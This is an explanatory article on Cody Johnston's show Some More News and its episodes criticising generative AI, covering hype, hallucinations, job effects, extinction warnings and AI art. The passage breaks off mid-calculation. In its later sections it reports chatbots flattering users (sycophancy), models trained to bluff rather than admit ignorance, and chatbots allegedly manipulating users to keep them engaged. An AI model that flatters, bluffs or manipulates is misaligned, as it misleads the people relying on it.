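# Some More News on AI: Cody Johnston's critique of ChatGPT and the generative AI boom

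## The show and the ChatGPT boom it responded to

Some More News is an American comedy series about current affairs, hosted by Cody Johnston, produced by Katy Stoll, and released on YouTube and as a podcast. Most episodes deal with American politics, but since June 2023 at least four have dealt with artificial intelligence. Their main target is generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The show has focused largely on who profits from exaggerating what the technology can do and whose work companies hope to replace with it.

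### From Cracked to an independent show

The series began in 2017 as Some News on Cracked, a humor website. TheTVDB, a database of television and web series, lists 26 episodes from that year, the last in December. The next season starts in March 2018, after Johnston and Stoll relaunched the show independently under its present name. Viewers funded it through Patreon, a site where people pay creators a regular sum.

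By June 2018 the pair were also making a looser companion podcast, Even More News. In its episode notes from that month, Some More News (2018) asked listeners for Patreon support. The notes also give a fair idea of the podcast's politics and tone. One set covers the separation of migrant families at the border, the White House adviser Stephen Miller ("he sucks") and the commentator Candace Owens ("she sucks"). The Streamy Awards, which honor online video, nominated the main show in their news category in 2019. Output has since settled at 40 or more episodes a year.

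Advertisers now pay for part of the show. The notes to Some More News' *What Are The Real Dangers Of A.I.?* (2023), the first of the AI episodes, include offers for a mattress cover, a VPN, CBD products and a nutritional supplement, and a link to a merchandise store. Bell and Barnes's *Why Does "AI" "Art" Suck So Much?* (2025) carried offers for the same supplement, a bidet, a deodorant and a home alarm system. None of these companies develops chatbots or image generators, so the show had no obvious sponsor to protect when it criticized the AI industry. It does have a stake in the 2025 episode's objection to corporations using AI images to devalue creative work, because its credited writers, editor and graphics artist do that work for a living.

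"Johnston's critique" is shorthand for the position of a small staff. Johnston delivers the argument alone, to camera, but the credits name him only as host. Head writer David Christopher Bell and Erik Barnes wrote the 2025 script, and Marco Siler-Gonzales did the research.

The *Some More News* page of PodcastOne, the show's distributor, lists the main show for Tuesdays and Even More News, which Stoll co-hosts, for Fridays. The four AI episodes, however, all came out on Wednesdays. The main show is a scripted monologue of about an hour on a single subject. Even More News is a conversation about the week's news, sometimes with a guest.

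### Telling a joke from a claim

PodcastOne promises a program that is "always fair, always well-researched, but most importantly, always entertaining". Ranking entertainment above fairness and research is partly a joke. Johnston moves between reporting, ridicule and silliness in the same tone of voice, which makes the show difficult for newcomers. Some listeners find this wearing, and one reviewer on Apple Podcasts titled a complaint "Hyper irony for the sake of it".

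In April 2024 the podcast feed of Some More News held three scripted episodes and three conversational episodes of Even More News. Only the scripted episodes linked to a document of sources. So when Johnston names a company, a sum of money or a study in a scripted episode, viewers can expect to find a source for it. The link shows that the writers were prepared to defend the claim, though not that the claim is true. The show also includes lines that nobody would think to check. The chapter titles of an episode on conspiracy theories include "January 6th Didn't Happen After All", which is a sarcastic summary of other people's beliefs, and "Warmbo is mad at Mimigrants", which concerns a character on the show.

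Several sentences in the descriptions of the AI episodes are harder to sort because they mix factual claims with commentary. The 2023 description mentions "the theory among some rich people" that AI will destroy civilization. It is easy to confirm that some rich people hold this theory. But the phrase also hints that their wealth has something to do with their belief, which a list of sources can't prove or disprove. Similarly, the word "suck", which the show has used of political opponents since 2018 and put in the titles of two AI episodes, expresses a verdict without giving reasons. Those have to come from elsewhere in the script, and they may be good or bad whatever one thinks of the joke.

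The writers sometimes start with an open question. In a 2024 episode on smartphones, they asked whether the devices cause depression and alienation, whether the worry is an overblown moral panic, or whether it is "a little of both". The descriptions of the AI episodes are not framed as open questions.

### How ChatGPT produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The idea of a machine that learns is about as old as AI research. A speaker on the Open University's *AI with Dr Paul Piwek and Mike Richards* (2026) recalled that Alan Turing, in his paper on machine intelligence, proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it. In much of the research that followed, programmers instead told the computer explicitly what it was supposed to know. Language models follow Turing's approach, in that they learn English grammar and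 the capitals of Europe without anyone entering them by hand.

Training begins with a vast amount of text, such as web pages, books and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. OpenAI made the first ChatGPT from successors of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. The function takes a sequence of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

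At the start of training, the model's guesses are worthless. For each guess, the training software looks up the token that came next and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it gave 0.8, the error is about 0.22. The software then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the error, and shifts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. To predict well across so much text, a model has to learn spelling, grammar and many facts, since facts often determine the next word.

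To write, the model uses the same prediction step in a loop. It computes the probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of many small predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

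Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The random draw is one reason two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it. To make a chatbot, OpenAI added further stages of training. First, people wrote examples of good replies, and the model learned to imitate them. Other people then ranked several replies to the same request, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored well with the second model. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

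The way chatbots are trained helps explain two common complaints about them, hallucination and sycophancy. Next-token prediction rewards likely continuations without checking whether they are true. A model can therefore present a false statement as fact, as fluently as a true one, which people in the field call a hallucination. Training on human feedback can reduce this problem, but if people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, it will also teach some degree of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter a user who is wrong.

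By the time of the show's 2026 episodes, developers were also training models on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check, and had connected them to web search and other tools. A description of the 2022 system is therefore a fair guide to what Johnston was discussing in 2023, but a less complete one for the later episodes.

### From November 2022 to June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on November 30, 2022. Other companies already had comparable systems. That July, Google had fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, for breaking its data security policy, after he claimed that one of its chatbots was sentient. In *It's a Machine's World*, a WNYC public radio program from early 2023, host Brooke Gladstone said people were talking about ChatGPT because OpenAI had released it while other big developers were holding their systems back for testing.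 She said OpenAI had let the public do the testing and gained publicity as well.

In January 2023, news outlets reported that Microsoft was preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. A reporter in a clip on On the Media's *I Robot* put the company's value at nearly $30 billion and its expected 2023 revenue at $200 million, so the valuation was close to 150 times that revenue. A multiple that high means a great deal of money depended on people believing that OpenAI would grow very fast, though it doesn't show that anyone was exaggerating.

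Competitors responded quickly. Microsoft built a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February, and Google opened its own, Bard, to some users in March. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the same month.

Alarm about AI grew alongside the investment. In late March an open letter called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it soon drew more than 1,000 signatures. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, issued a much shorter statement. WIRED's *AI Won't Wipe Out Humanity (Yet)* summarized it for podcast listeners as a call for society to take the threat from AI as seriously as nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that had set off the boom.

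Some More News released its first AI episode fifteen days later. Its complaint about hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and help attract money or attention, was not new. Months earlier, Gladstone had told WNYC's listeners that "media hype and oceans of ready money" were driving the technology. The Some More News description mentioned the hype, corporations' hope that AI would save them money, and the fear of extinction.

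### The AI episodes

Between June 2023 and June 2026 the show gave at least these four episodes to AI:

- June 14, 2023, *What Are The Real Dangers Of A.I.?* (57 minutes): hype, corporate cost-cutting and the belief that AI will destroy civilization.
- January 8, 2025, *Why Does "AI" "Art" Suck So Much?* (60 minutes): the look of AI images, their appeal to fascists and their use as a cheap substitute for creative work.
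- January 21, 2026, *Data Centers Suck* (54 minutes): the rapid construction of data centers, and the investment behind it.
- March 4, 2026, *A.I. Is Messing With Our Mental Health* (55 minutes): chatbots' effects on their users, and the trustworthiness of the executives who sell them.

TheTVDB's season counts give 124 episodes for 2023 through 2025, and the nineteenth episode of 2026, Some More News' *The Supreme Court v. Voting Rights* (2026), came out on June 17. The four episodes on the list are a little under 3 percent of those 143. Almost nineteen months separate the first two, and exactly six weeks separate the last two. In 2023 much of the argument concerned what AI might do and whether to believe the people making predictions about it. By 2026 the writers could discuss existing buildings and the experiences of people who had spent long hours with chatbots.

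The show's written summaries of these episodes are short, and none comes with a transcript. The 2023 episode has one sentence of description and a link to a sources document, and the 2026 episodes have one sentence each. A single sentence can establish the subject and usually the attitude, but not what evidence Johnston offered or what he conceded, and a comedian's concessions are easily lost in a one-line summary. The 2025 episode has the fullest entry, with credits and a timed list of seven chapters. The episode spent more than sixteen minutes on the creative intent behind art and fewer than five on the energy that AI consumes, a subject the show returned to at full length a year later.

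## The June 2023 episode: inflated claims, errors, job cuts and extinction warnings

The title *What Are The Real Dangers Of A.I.?* implies that some of the dangers people were discussing in June 2023 were not real, and the description suggests that the end of civilization was one of them. Some More News stated as fact that corporations "are desperate" to save money with AI, but called the end of civilization a "theory" and attributed it to the rich. The description gives no examples, but other critics made the same arguments in detail, and readers can check their versions against what has happened since.

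### Hype about what models can do

AI hype was common in the spring of 2023. In March, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that the comparison group probably included many people who had already failed the exam. Against a more typical group, the model scored below the 69th percentile. At the start of June, news sites reported that an AI-controlled Air Force drone had killed its human operator in a simulation. The colonel who had told the story then said it was a thought experiment and nobody had run the simulation. Popular news stories about AI were "nearly all lies", according to the description of *The AI Con* (2023), an episode of the podcast It Could Happen Here that came out the day after Johnston's.

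Complaints of this kind concern particular claims, and many of them were correct. Skeptics often went further and said that the technology itself was shallow. Michigan Public (2024) listed reasons to think AI is overrated, the first being that current systems are not very intelligent and that chatbots resemble a magic trick. According to the publisher's summary of *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna answer "definitely not" to the question of whether computers are about to become better than humans at everything. That answer is partly a forecast, and forecasts about what models would fail to do have had a poor record.

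Mathematics gives the clearest measurements. In December 2024 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with exact numerical answers, most of them too long to guess by luck. Models solved 2 percent of the problems at first. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), people expected scores to stay under 5 percent for years, but they reached 10 to 25 percent within months. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90 percent. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, which might have been grounds for suspicion if other companies' models had not also done well on it.

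On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The proof was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than humans had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

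The checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics, described the process in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

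Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, so the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the claim was true. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a report on a Chinese business site, records that Alpöge admitted the timing was terrible and denied any commercial motive. It also gives his account of the collaboration, in which he chose the direction and Claude supplied the crucial chain of argument. A viewer who had learned from 2023 to dismiss announcements because of who profits from them would have wrongly dismissed this one.

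The proof has not yet given mathematicians an explanation. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Progress has been quick outside mathematics too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments where players must work out the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November the foundation verified a score of 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. Quoting only the 100 percent score would be hype, but even the standard score is a rise of about 70 points in eight months.

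*FrontierMat* (2026) tested models on problems from materials research, and all five general-purpose models failed on 129 of them. The results also show that an easy test can hide differences in ability. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family both scored about 95 percent on an older materials test, a tenth of a point apart, but their scores differed by 18.7 points on the new one.

### Why models still make things up

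In 2023 chatbots' mistakes were the best evidence that companies were overselling them. On June 8, six days before the episode, a federal judge in New York questioned two lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The decisions had plausible names and docket numbers, and ChatGPT had told one of the lawyers that they were real.

Kalai and colleagues explained such errors more fully in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

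Their account has two parts. The first concerns the initial training on text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough can spell words it has rarely seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a model that has not memorized one has nothing to infer it from. Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing two tasks, producing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that could do the first perfectly would also provide a way of doing the second. Roughly, and leaving out some correction terms, they proved that

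rate of errors when generating ≥ 2 × rate of errors when judging

A simpler bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If a tenth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model with no further training should get at least about a tenth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every sentence in the text is true, so cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent these errors.

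The argument grew out of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that appeared five months after the episode. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala had no separate notion of truth and counted as a fact anything that the source of the training documents might contain. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The theorem therefore limits how far a model can go beyond its sources without risk, which is a little different from showing that it must tell its users falsehoods. The 2025 paper brought the theory closer to ordinary use by including the user's question.

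A model could avoid many of these errors by admitting ignorance. The second part of the explanation is that developers have mostly rewarded it for doing the opposite. On a typical benchmark a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly. Its average score from guessing is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

and its score from admitting ignorance is 0. Over a hundred such questions, the guesser earns about 20 points and makes about 80 false statements, while the honest model earns nothing. Developers who train their models toward high scores on tests like this are teaching them to bluff.

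Kalai and colleagues proposed that test instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and that graders deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points, so the same guess with a 20 percent chance of being right would score 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

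This works well only if a model can estimate its own chances decently, and the evidence that it can is mixed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 mathematical conjectures and state how likely it was to settle each one. They later cut the list to 87, partly because some of the conjectures had already been resolved. The stated odds were useful for ranking the problems but "badly wrong" as probabilities. These were research problems that the model had judged it would probably solve, so the result may not carry over to questions about birthdays. But it suggests that a model can tell which of two questions is harder without knowing whether its chance of being right is above 75 percent.

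How much this matters to users depends on how often the errors occur. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had previously got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Random errors could produce a drop of that size, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get five answers in a row right only about 86 percent of the time. The single-try score is the relevant one for someone who asks a chatbot one question. A company that wants a chatbot to handle thousands of customers unsupervised has more reason to care about the consistency score.

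Exam questions are also better defined than the ones people normally ask. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries grade about 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. News is a hard test because it changes quickly, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. Still, one answer in five is a lot for products that millions of people were already using to follow events, and the skeptics of 2023 were right about errors for longer than anyone would have expected from the companies' demonstrations.

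### Saving money on workers

Companies were open about wanting to save money. In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI and automation could replace about 7,800 of the company's back-office jobs within five years. The same month the British telecoms group BT announced up to 55,000 job cuts by 2030 and expected AI to account for roughly 10,000 of them. Hollywood's writers were on strike, partly over AI, and the Some More News feed included *The WGA Strike, Streaming Villains, and Bad AI Scripts w/ Jen D'Angelo*.

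Naked Capitalism's *The Bogus Justification for AI Uptake* (2025) offers one way to reconcile the complaint that AI is overhyped with the complaint that it will take people's jobs. It argues that AI is "yet another tool to discipline labor" whether or not it performs well, because employees who believe that software could replace them are less likely to ask for a raise or refuse to cut corners. The article compares AI with offshoring, citing the technology writer Robert Cringely's claim that companies kept sending work abroad after they knew it was failing, because investors would have punished them for stopping.

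If that is right, we should expect some companies to cut staff and later regret it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. One company's reversal proves little, though, and the original decision might have worked with a better model.

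The strongest reply to the labor argument is that most of the predicted damage did not appear in the first few years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, which saved them about 3 percent of their time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent.

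Averages over all workers can hide losses among people seeking a first job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The drop was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks and absent where they use it mainly as an aid. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, such as technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed.

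The two findings are compatible, because employers can keep existing staff on much the same pay and hours but stop replacing juniors who leave, so graduates find fewer openings. But the Danish data end in 2024 and the American data in 2025, before the models that wrote 17 million lines of proof. As those models improve, the complaint about hype becomes weaker and the complaint about jobs more serious. Bill Gates has since written an essay on the transition to AI that puts jobs among his main concerns, as the law firm Paul, Weiss noted on its podcast.

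### Extinction warnings and who gains from them

The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 30 had put the "theory among some rich people" in the headlines. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people signed it. The signatories included Altman, the head of Google DeepMind and many researchers.

A warning from the head of an AI company can work as an advertisement, because saying a product might end civilization implies that it is very powerful. The Markup (2024) asked "Is it just marketing?" about Sam Altman, who was reportedly seeking trillions of dollars for AI chips and data centers. The article argued that the more dangerous the technology sounds, the more attention and investment it attracts. The publisher's summary of Bender and Hanna's book treats fears of both an AI takeover and mass job loss as symptoms of corporate hype, which would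 also count against the half of the Some More News episode about labor.

Critics could point to Altman's conduct in May 2023. He told the US Senate that a new agency should license powerful AI systems, a rule that large companies could afford more easily than small ones. A week later he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the law being drafted there, and then withdrew the remark.

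On the other hand, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private. Hendrycks organized the statement, so he is not a neutral witness. But if his account is accurate, marketing can't be the whole explanation, because fears expressed only in private don't work as advertising.

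Not all of the AI boom's rich supporters believed the extinction warnings. On June 6, 2023, eight days before Johnston's episode, the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error". Andreessen also suspected that some of the people giving warnings wanted regulation to shut out their competitors, which was much the same accusation as that of the boom's critics on the left.

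Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made the current systems possible, is the signatory hardest to explain away. According to Transcend, a peace-journalism site, he had resigned from Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal and another founder of the field, also signed. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, said in WNYC's *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer* that existing systems could not run a company and could manage "short tasks, but not long ones". That assessment is now out of date, but it was an odd one to give if the aim was to make the product sound powerful.

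AI company employees have also issued warnings that their employers would not have chosen as publicity. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which fits Johnston's critique. Barrabi (2024) reported in the *New York Post* that the letter listed misinformation and growing inequality as risks alongside human extinction.

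That list bears on the other common objection, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms already occurring. Some skeptics quoted by The New York Times thought AI too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. The concern about distraction is reasonable, because time and money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They showed some of their 10,800 American and British participants news about catastrophic risks. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which remained their greater concern. The experiments don't show whether legislators or charities react the same way.

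None of this establishes that AI will destroy civilization. Hinton could be sincere and mistaken, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of ability, which is only one of the things a system would need to overpower people. But this evidence does make the technology's immaturity a much weaker reason to dismiss the risk than it was in 2023. The warnings have also become more specific. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a slowdown could cost some of the signatories money.

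## The 2025 and 2026 episodes: AI images, creative work and chatbots' effects on users

In *Why Does "AI" "Art" Suck So Much?*, the show's January 2025 episode on AI, Bell and Barnes set out to explain why AI images look odd, why they are popular with fascists, and why corporations hope they will "cheapen the valuable work of creatives". None of the episode's seven chapter titles mentions extinction. The chapter on why the images look bad lasts just over four minutes, while the one on their political appeal lasts almost eleven and the one on corporations about ten. Most of the remaining time goes to creative intent and the charge that AI art is lazy. Dividing the hour this way was prudent, because developers can fix an ugly image more easily than they can answer an objection to how it was made.

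### How noise becomes a picture

Leading image generators of the time, such as Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Developers start with a huge collection of captioned pictures and add random noise to them, from a light grain to complete static. If x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise, the noisy version at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

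where aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The model receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and estimates the noise. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the squared error of that estimate smaller.

To make a new picture, the software starts with random noise. The model estimates the noise, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, and the software removes some of it. This process repeats a few dozen times. The early rounds set the composition, and the later ones add detail.

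Nothing in this procedure requires a house style, and in principle the output could be as varied as the training pictures. Much of the sameness comes from a later adjustment called guidance. At each step the model makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the software exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

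At w = 1 the prompt has its ordinary weight. Stable Diffusion users commonly set w at about 7.5, which makes pictures match the prompt better but also makes them more alike and often too saturated. Developers make pictures still more alike when they select training pictures that score well for attractiveness or tune a model to users' favorites. A short prompt leaves most details open, and the model fills them in with whatever has been popular.

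Arend Hintze and colleagues showed how strong this pull is in *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs* (2025). They had one model draw a picture from a prompt, a second model describe it, and the first model draw a new picture from that description, for 100 rounds. Over 700 runs from varied starting points, the pictures drifted toward about a dozen stock subjects, such as lighthouses and grand interiors. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music". A careful illustrator would choose and reject pictures along the way, but nobody did so in these runs.

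### Whether people can tell

In late 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 11,000 readers to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI images. He reported the results in *How Did You Do on the AI Art Turing Test?* The median score was 60 percent, where guessing would give 50, which is lower than we would expect if AI images simply looked bad. The two pictures that readers most often named as their favorite were both AI images, and they were also the top two among readers who said they loathed AI art. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, so we can't conclude much from the test about the average image on Facebook, but it does show that a person with some taste could get good pictures out of these systems before the episode came out.

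Thomas Roca and colleagues at Microsoft ran a larger and more recent test, mostly of realistic images, in *How Good Are Humans at Detecting AI-Generated Images?* (2025). About 12,500 people made 287,000 judgments and got 62 percent right. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes. Companies have since replaced many of the generators used in the test with newer ones that make fewer telltale mistakes, such as mangled hands and garbled lettering.

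Professionals also fail to spot AI-generated images. Willison (2025) quotes Ben Collins, chief executive of the satirical newspaper The Onion, apologizing that his art team had used a stock picture without realizing it was partly AI-generated. Mistaking human work for AI output can be more hurtful. Willison (2024) quotes an artist with decades of experience who was "genuinely pretty upset" after people spread a detection site's false verdict on their work.

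Craphound's *Why I don't like AI art* (2025), a podcast reading of a column by the novelist Cory Doctorow, contains an argument from intent, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can tell that AI made a work. Doctorow thinks an artist tries to put a "big, numinous, irreducible feeling" into a work so that an audience will feel something like it. He argues that someone who types a sentence into an image generator supplies only a sentence's worth of intention, which the model spreads over a million pixels.

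The US Copyright Office took a similar view three weeks after the episode, concluding that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over an image to make them its author. People who arrange or substantially alter what the model produces may still qualify. That distinction is sensible, and it means the charge of laziness applies only to some ways of using the tools. One host of The CyberWire's *The FAIK Files* (2025) conceded that most AI art is "slop" but had grown less worried about the future of art through experimenting with the tools, reasoning that people who love making things will keep doing so whether or not it pays.

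What people believe about how a picture was made also changes how much they like it. In *Humans Versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures and said that humans had made some of them. People rated the supposedly human pictures as more beautiful, more profound and worth more money. This preference isn't necessarily prejudice, since people also reasonably care whether a love letter is a form letter.

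### Why fascists would love AI images

*AI*, an essay by Gareth Watkins in New Socialist, appeared a month after the episode and made much the same political claim, that "the right loves AI-generated imagery". Watkins attributes this partly to the right's hatred of working people and partly to its alliance with the technology industry. An illustrated piece in F Newsmagazine (2025), published by the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, goes further, arguing that "the cruelty is the point" in aesthetics as in policy and that the people who share these images see the harm to artists and to Black and Brown communities as an advantage.

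404 Media's *The AI Slop Presidency* traces Donald Trump's interest in AI images to the summer of 2024, when he claimed that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets, and his supporters generated pictures of him rescuing cats and dogs. As president he has posted AI images of himself wearing a crown. During the "No Kings" protests he shared a video that 404 Media's *News Outlets Won't Describe Trump's AI Video For What It Is* describes as the president "pooping on America".

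The obvious reply is that people of all politics use these tools. Watkins's own essay mentions a video, later withdrawn, in which Britain's Labour Party presented its policies as talking animals. In August 2025 the press office of Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, mocked Trump with AI images in Trump's own style. Very few of the 130 million people who used ChatGPT's new image generator in the week or so after OpenAI added it in March 2025 can have been fascists. They made 700 million pictures, many of them family photos redrawn as Japanese animation.

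The show's wording is also loose, with "fascists" in its description and "Conservatives" in its chapter title. The narrower claim, that Trump's circle likes AI images, is well supported. 404 Media's explanation is that the images allow his team to make media that would not otherwise exist. A politician who wanted a picture of something that never happened used to need a willing artist. But this isn't evidence of what most conservative voters like, and it doesn't make the images fascist when someone else uses them.

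On Ten Thousand Posts' podcast *The Revolution Will Not Be Ghiblified*, Watkins suggested that critics may do better to keep telling people that AI images look horrible than to talk about the environment. That could work as social pressure, but the judgment of taste will persuade fewer people as the images improve. Alexander's readers were already choosing AI images as favorites.

### Cheaper creative work

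Hollywood's writers had won some protection by the time of the episode. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting agreement, AI could not write or rewrite a script, and its output could not count as source material. The second rule protected pay, because writers earn less for adapting existing material than for an original script. Without it, a studio could have generated a rough draft and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Writers could use AI with the company's consent, but the company could not require them to, and it had to disclose any AI-generated material it gave them. The two sides left open whether studios could train models on old scripts.

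Illustrators mostly work freelance and have no such contract. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied job posts on a large freelancing platform up to July 2023. After image generators became widely available, posts for image creation fell 17 percent relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do. This is fairly good evidence that the generators caused the drop, because the study compared kinds of work on the same site over the same months. The study measured demand, not artists' earnings.

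The evidence on income comes mostly from surveys. In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, asked its members about generative AI. Of the illustrators who replied, 26 percent said they had already lost work to it and 37 percent said it had reduced the value of their income. Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge found in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025) that 39 percent of 258 novelists thought AI had already cut their earnings. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such surveys, and they can't always know why a client stopped hiring them. But the survey results agree with the freelancing data.

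A blind test of prose suggests that the pressure will grow. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, compared imitations of 50 well-known authors by graduates of writing programs and by AI models. Expert readers strongly preferred the humans' work when the models had only instructions and examples. After the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's. The median cost per author was $81, over 99 percent less than a professional would charge. These results strengthen the show's complaint about corporations but weaken its complaint about quality, since a cheap substitute threatens artists most when customers like it.

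### How approval turns into flattery

The March 4, 2026, episode, *A.I. Is Messing With Our Mental Health*, turned from creative workers to chatbot users. Some More News said that chatbots "manipulate people to engage for as long as possible". Training on human approval can produce flattery without the plan that the word "manipulate" suggests.

Suppose that raters prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 60 percent of the time. The model that learns to predict their rankings will score the flattering reply higher by

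ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

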